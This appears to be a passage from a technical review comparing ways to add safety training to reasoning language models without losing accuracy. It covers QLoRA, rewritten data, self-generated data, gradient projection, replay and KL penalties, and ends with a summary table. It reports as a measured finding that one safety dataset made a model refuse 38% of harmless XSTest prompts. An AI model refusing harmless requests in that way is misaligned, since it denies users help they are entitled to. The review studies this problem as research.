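Combining rewritten data with QLoRA gave one of the best results of any remedy. Compared with full fine-tuning on the same rewritten data, QLoRA raised MATH500 accuracy from 65.6% to 80.8% and GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 44.9%. The overall gain of 10.5 points is probably too large to be noise, since changing "This is" to "Below is" in the rewriting prompt moved the average by only two points, though it moved some individual scores by six or seven.

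QLoRA training on the original data barely changed the model, so the preserved reasoning is weak evidence that QLoRA protects it. The model's scores on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and all three safety tests were identical to the starting model's. This is surprising after 15 epochs (about 940 updates), since the same settings raised safety by 60 points with the rewritten data.

A fault in the run, such as an adapter that failed to load during testing, would explain the identical scores better than a small update would. The model may already have given some refusals in its own style, so that a small update was enough to make them common, while DirectRefusal's stock sentence needed a larger one. But even a small update should have changed at least a few safety scores. LoRA can learn from this dataset, since harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 54.0% to 0.6% when Lee and colleagues used LoRA to train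 the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation on it.

Without an equally safe QLoRA model trained on the original data to fill the empty cell, we can't estimate how much rewriting adds to QLoRA. The two columns for rewritten data are also hard to compare, because full fine-tuning ran for 5 epochs at a learning rate of 5e-5, while QLoRA ran for 15 at 1e-5. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have kept much of the same accuracy, so QLoRA's advantage may come from its lower learning rate as well as its low rank.

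The reasoning tests also had a 5,000-token limit, and neither QLoRA model has a score for over-refusal. Still, the result suggests that familiar data and restricted updates work well together.

The ThinkSafe experiments partly fill the gap, because Lee and colleagues used LoRA for every fine-tuning dataset. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 47.5% to 40.0% after DirectRefusal and to 40.4% after STAR-1, but was 48.8% after ThinkSafe, which trains on the model's own responses. LoRA alone therefore didn't prevent a loss on hard problems, and self-generated data apparently did. The difference of nearly nine points between ThinkSafe and DirectRefusal is suggestive but not conclusive, because the test had only 30 problems with eight answers to each.

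On Qwen3-8B, the choice of data mattered much less for reasoning. AIME 2024 accuracy was 74.2% before training, 74.6% after DirectRefusal and 72.9% after ThinkSafe. However, DirectRefusal made the model refuse 38% of the harmless prompts on XSTest, compared with 1% for ThinkSafe. Better data can therefore be useful even when LoRA already preserves reasoning.

None of these experiments uses full fine-tuning, so they don't vary parameter protection. The gains from adding a KL term to ThinkSafe are the most direct evidence that two of the remedies that need less compute can work together, but they come from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

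### Projection on top of replay

A developer would want to know whether parameter protection still helps when the training data already includes reasoning problems. SAVeR², by Sun, Liu and colleagues, comes closest to addressing this.

As with OGPSA, projecting away a single reasoning gradient amounts to giving replay an extra weight that adapts at each step. When the safety gradient gₛ conflicts with the reasoning gradient gᵣ, the full update direction is

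g̃ₛ + β₁gᵣ = gₛ + (β₁ + c)gᵣ, where c = −(gₛ·gᵣ)/‖gᵣ‖²

In the earlier example, gₛ was (2, −4) and gᵣ was (3, 4), so c is 10/25, or 0.4. If the replay weight β₁ is also 0.4, training with projection gives the same step as training without it at a replay weight of 0.8.

Removing projection in the ablation also reduces the effective weight on reasoning replay. The right baseline would be replay with a larger β₁, tuned to reach the same safety. Without it, we can't tell whether an adaptive weight is better than a well-chosen constant one.

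The paper's definition of the safety tax for a single step also favours projection, because it compares the update with one that trains on reasoning alone. In the example with β₁ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, a step without projection lowers the reasoning loss by 1.5, while a reasoning-only step lowers it by 2.5. The definition counts the difference of 1.0 as a tax, even though reasoning improved. A developer cares more about whether the final model is worse than the starting one, and replay alone can prevent that.

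The ablations on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation suggest that projection and the reasoning problems each help a little. Removing projection lowered the MATH-500 score as much as removing the reasoning problems did, but lowered the LiveCodeBench score only a third as much. The benefit of projection may be small partly because SAVeR² already selects reasoning problems that conflict little with safety.

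### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested masking, replay and a KL penalty together on a model with long reasoning traces. None of the comparisons above includes RPSA or any other Fisher mask, so the method that most directly protects reasoning weights has not been compared directly with the simplest alternatives.

Indirect evidence comes from the reverse problem of keeping a model safe while it learns new tasks. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared a KL penalty with O-LoRA, which keeps the low-rank updates for different tasks in separate directions. After Qwen2.5 had learned a series of tasks, attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time with ordinary training, 33.5% with the KL penalty and 16.5% with O-LoRA. The paper's own method, which trains only on examples with moderate gradients, had the lowest rate, 10.2%. Training on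 a random selection of examples gave 31.1%, so the choice of examples accounted for most of the gain.

On Llama 3.1, the KL penalty again made almost no difference, with a rate of 43.6% compared with 44.2% for ordinary training. A penalty based on Fisher information also failed to preserve safety. The paper attributes this to the method protecting parameters that matter for tasks rather than for alignment. It is still unclear whether Fisher scores computed on reasoning traces would protect reasoning. The results suggest that restricting directions can work better than a KL penalty, and that choosing better training data can work better than either.

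The table summarises the comparisons for safety training.

| Study | Model type | Remedies compared | Hardest benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Chat, 7B and 8B | OGPSA, data mixing, LoRA, merging | GPQA | OGPSA had the best trade-off, but the only mixture tested was heavy and had no reasoning traces |
| Niu and colleagues, ablation | Chat | NSPO, KL penalty | Five general tests, shown only in a chart | NSPO was safer at similar general ability, against one value of β |
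| Niu and colleagues, main results | Chat, 7B and 8B | NSPO, BFPO, DPO-Mix | OlympiadBench | NSPO was safer, and BFPO matched or slightly beat it on general ability |
| Xie and colleagues | Reasoning, 7B | QLoRA, rewritten data | GPQA | The combination kept reasoning and safety high, but QLoRA alone taught no safety |
| Lee and colleagues | Reasoning, 0.6B to 8B | Different safety data, all with LoRA | AIME 2024 | Self-generated data preserved more reasoning on some models |
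| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Reasoning, 7B to 14B | LoRA, full fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | LoRA kept most of the accuracy, with no replay or KL penalty for comparison |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | Reasoning, 7B | Projection, replay | LiveCodeBench | Removing replay cost 3.6 points and removing projection cost 1.2 |
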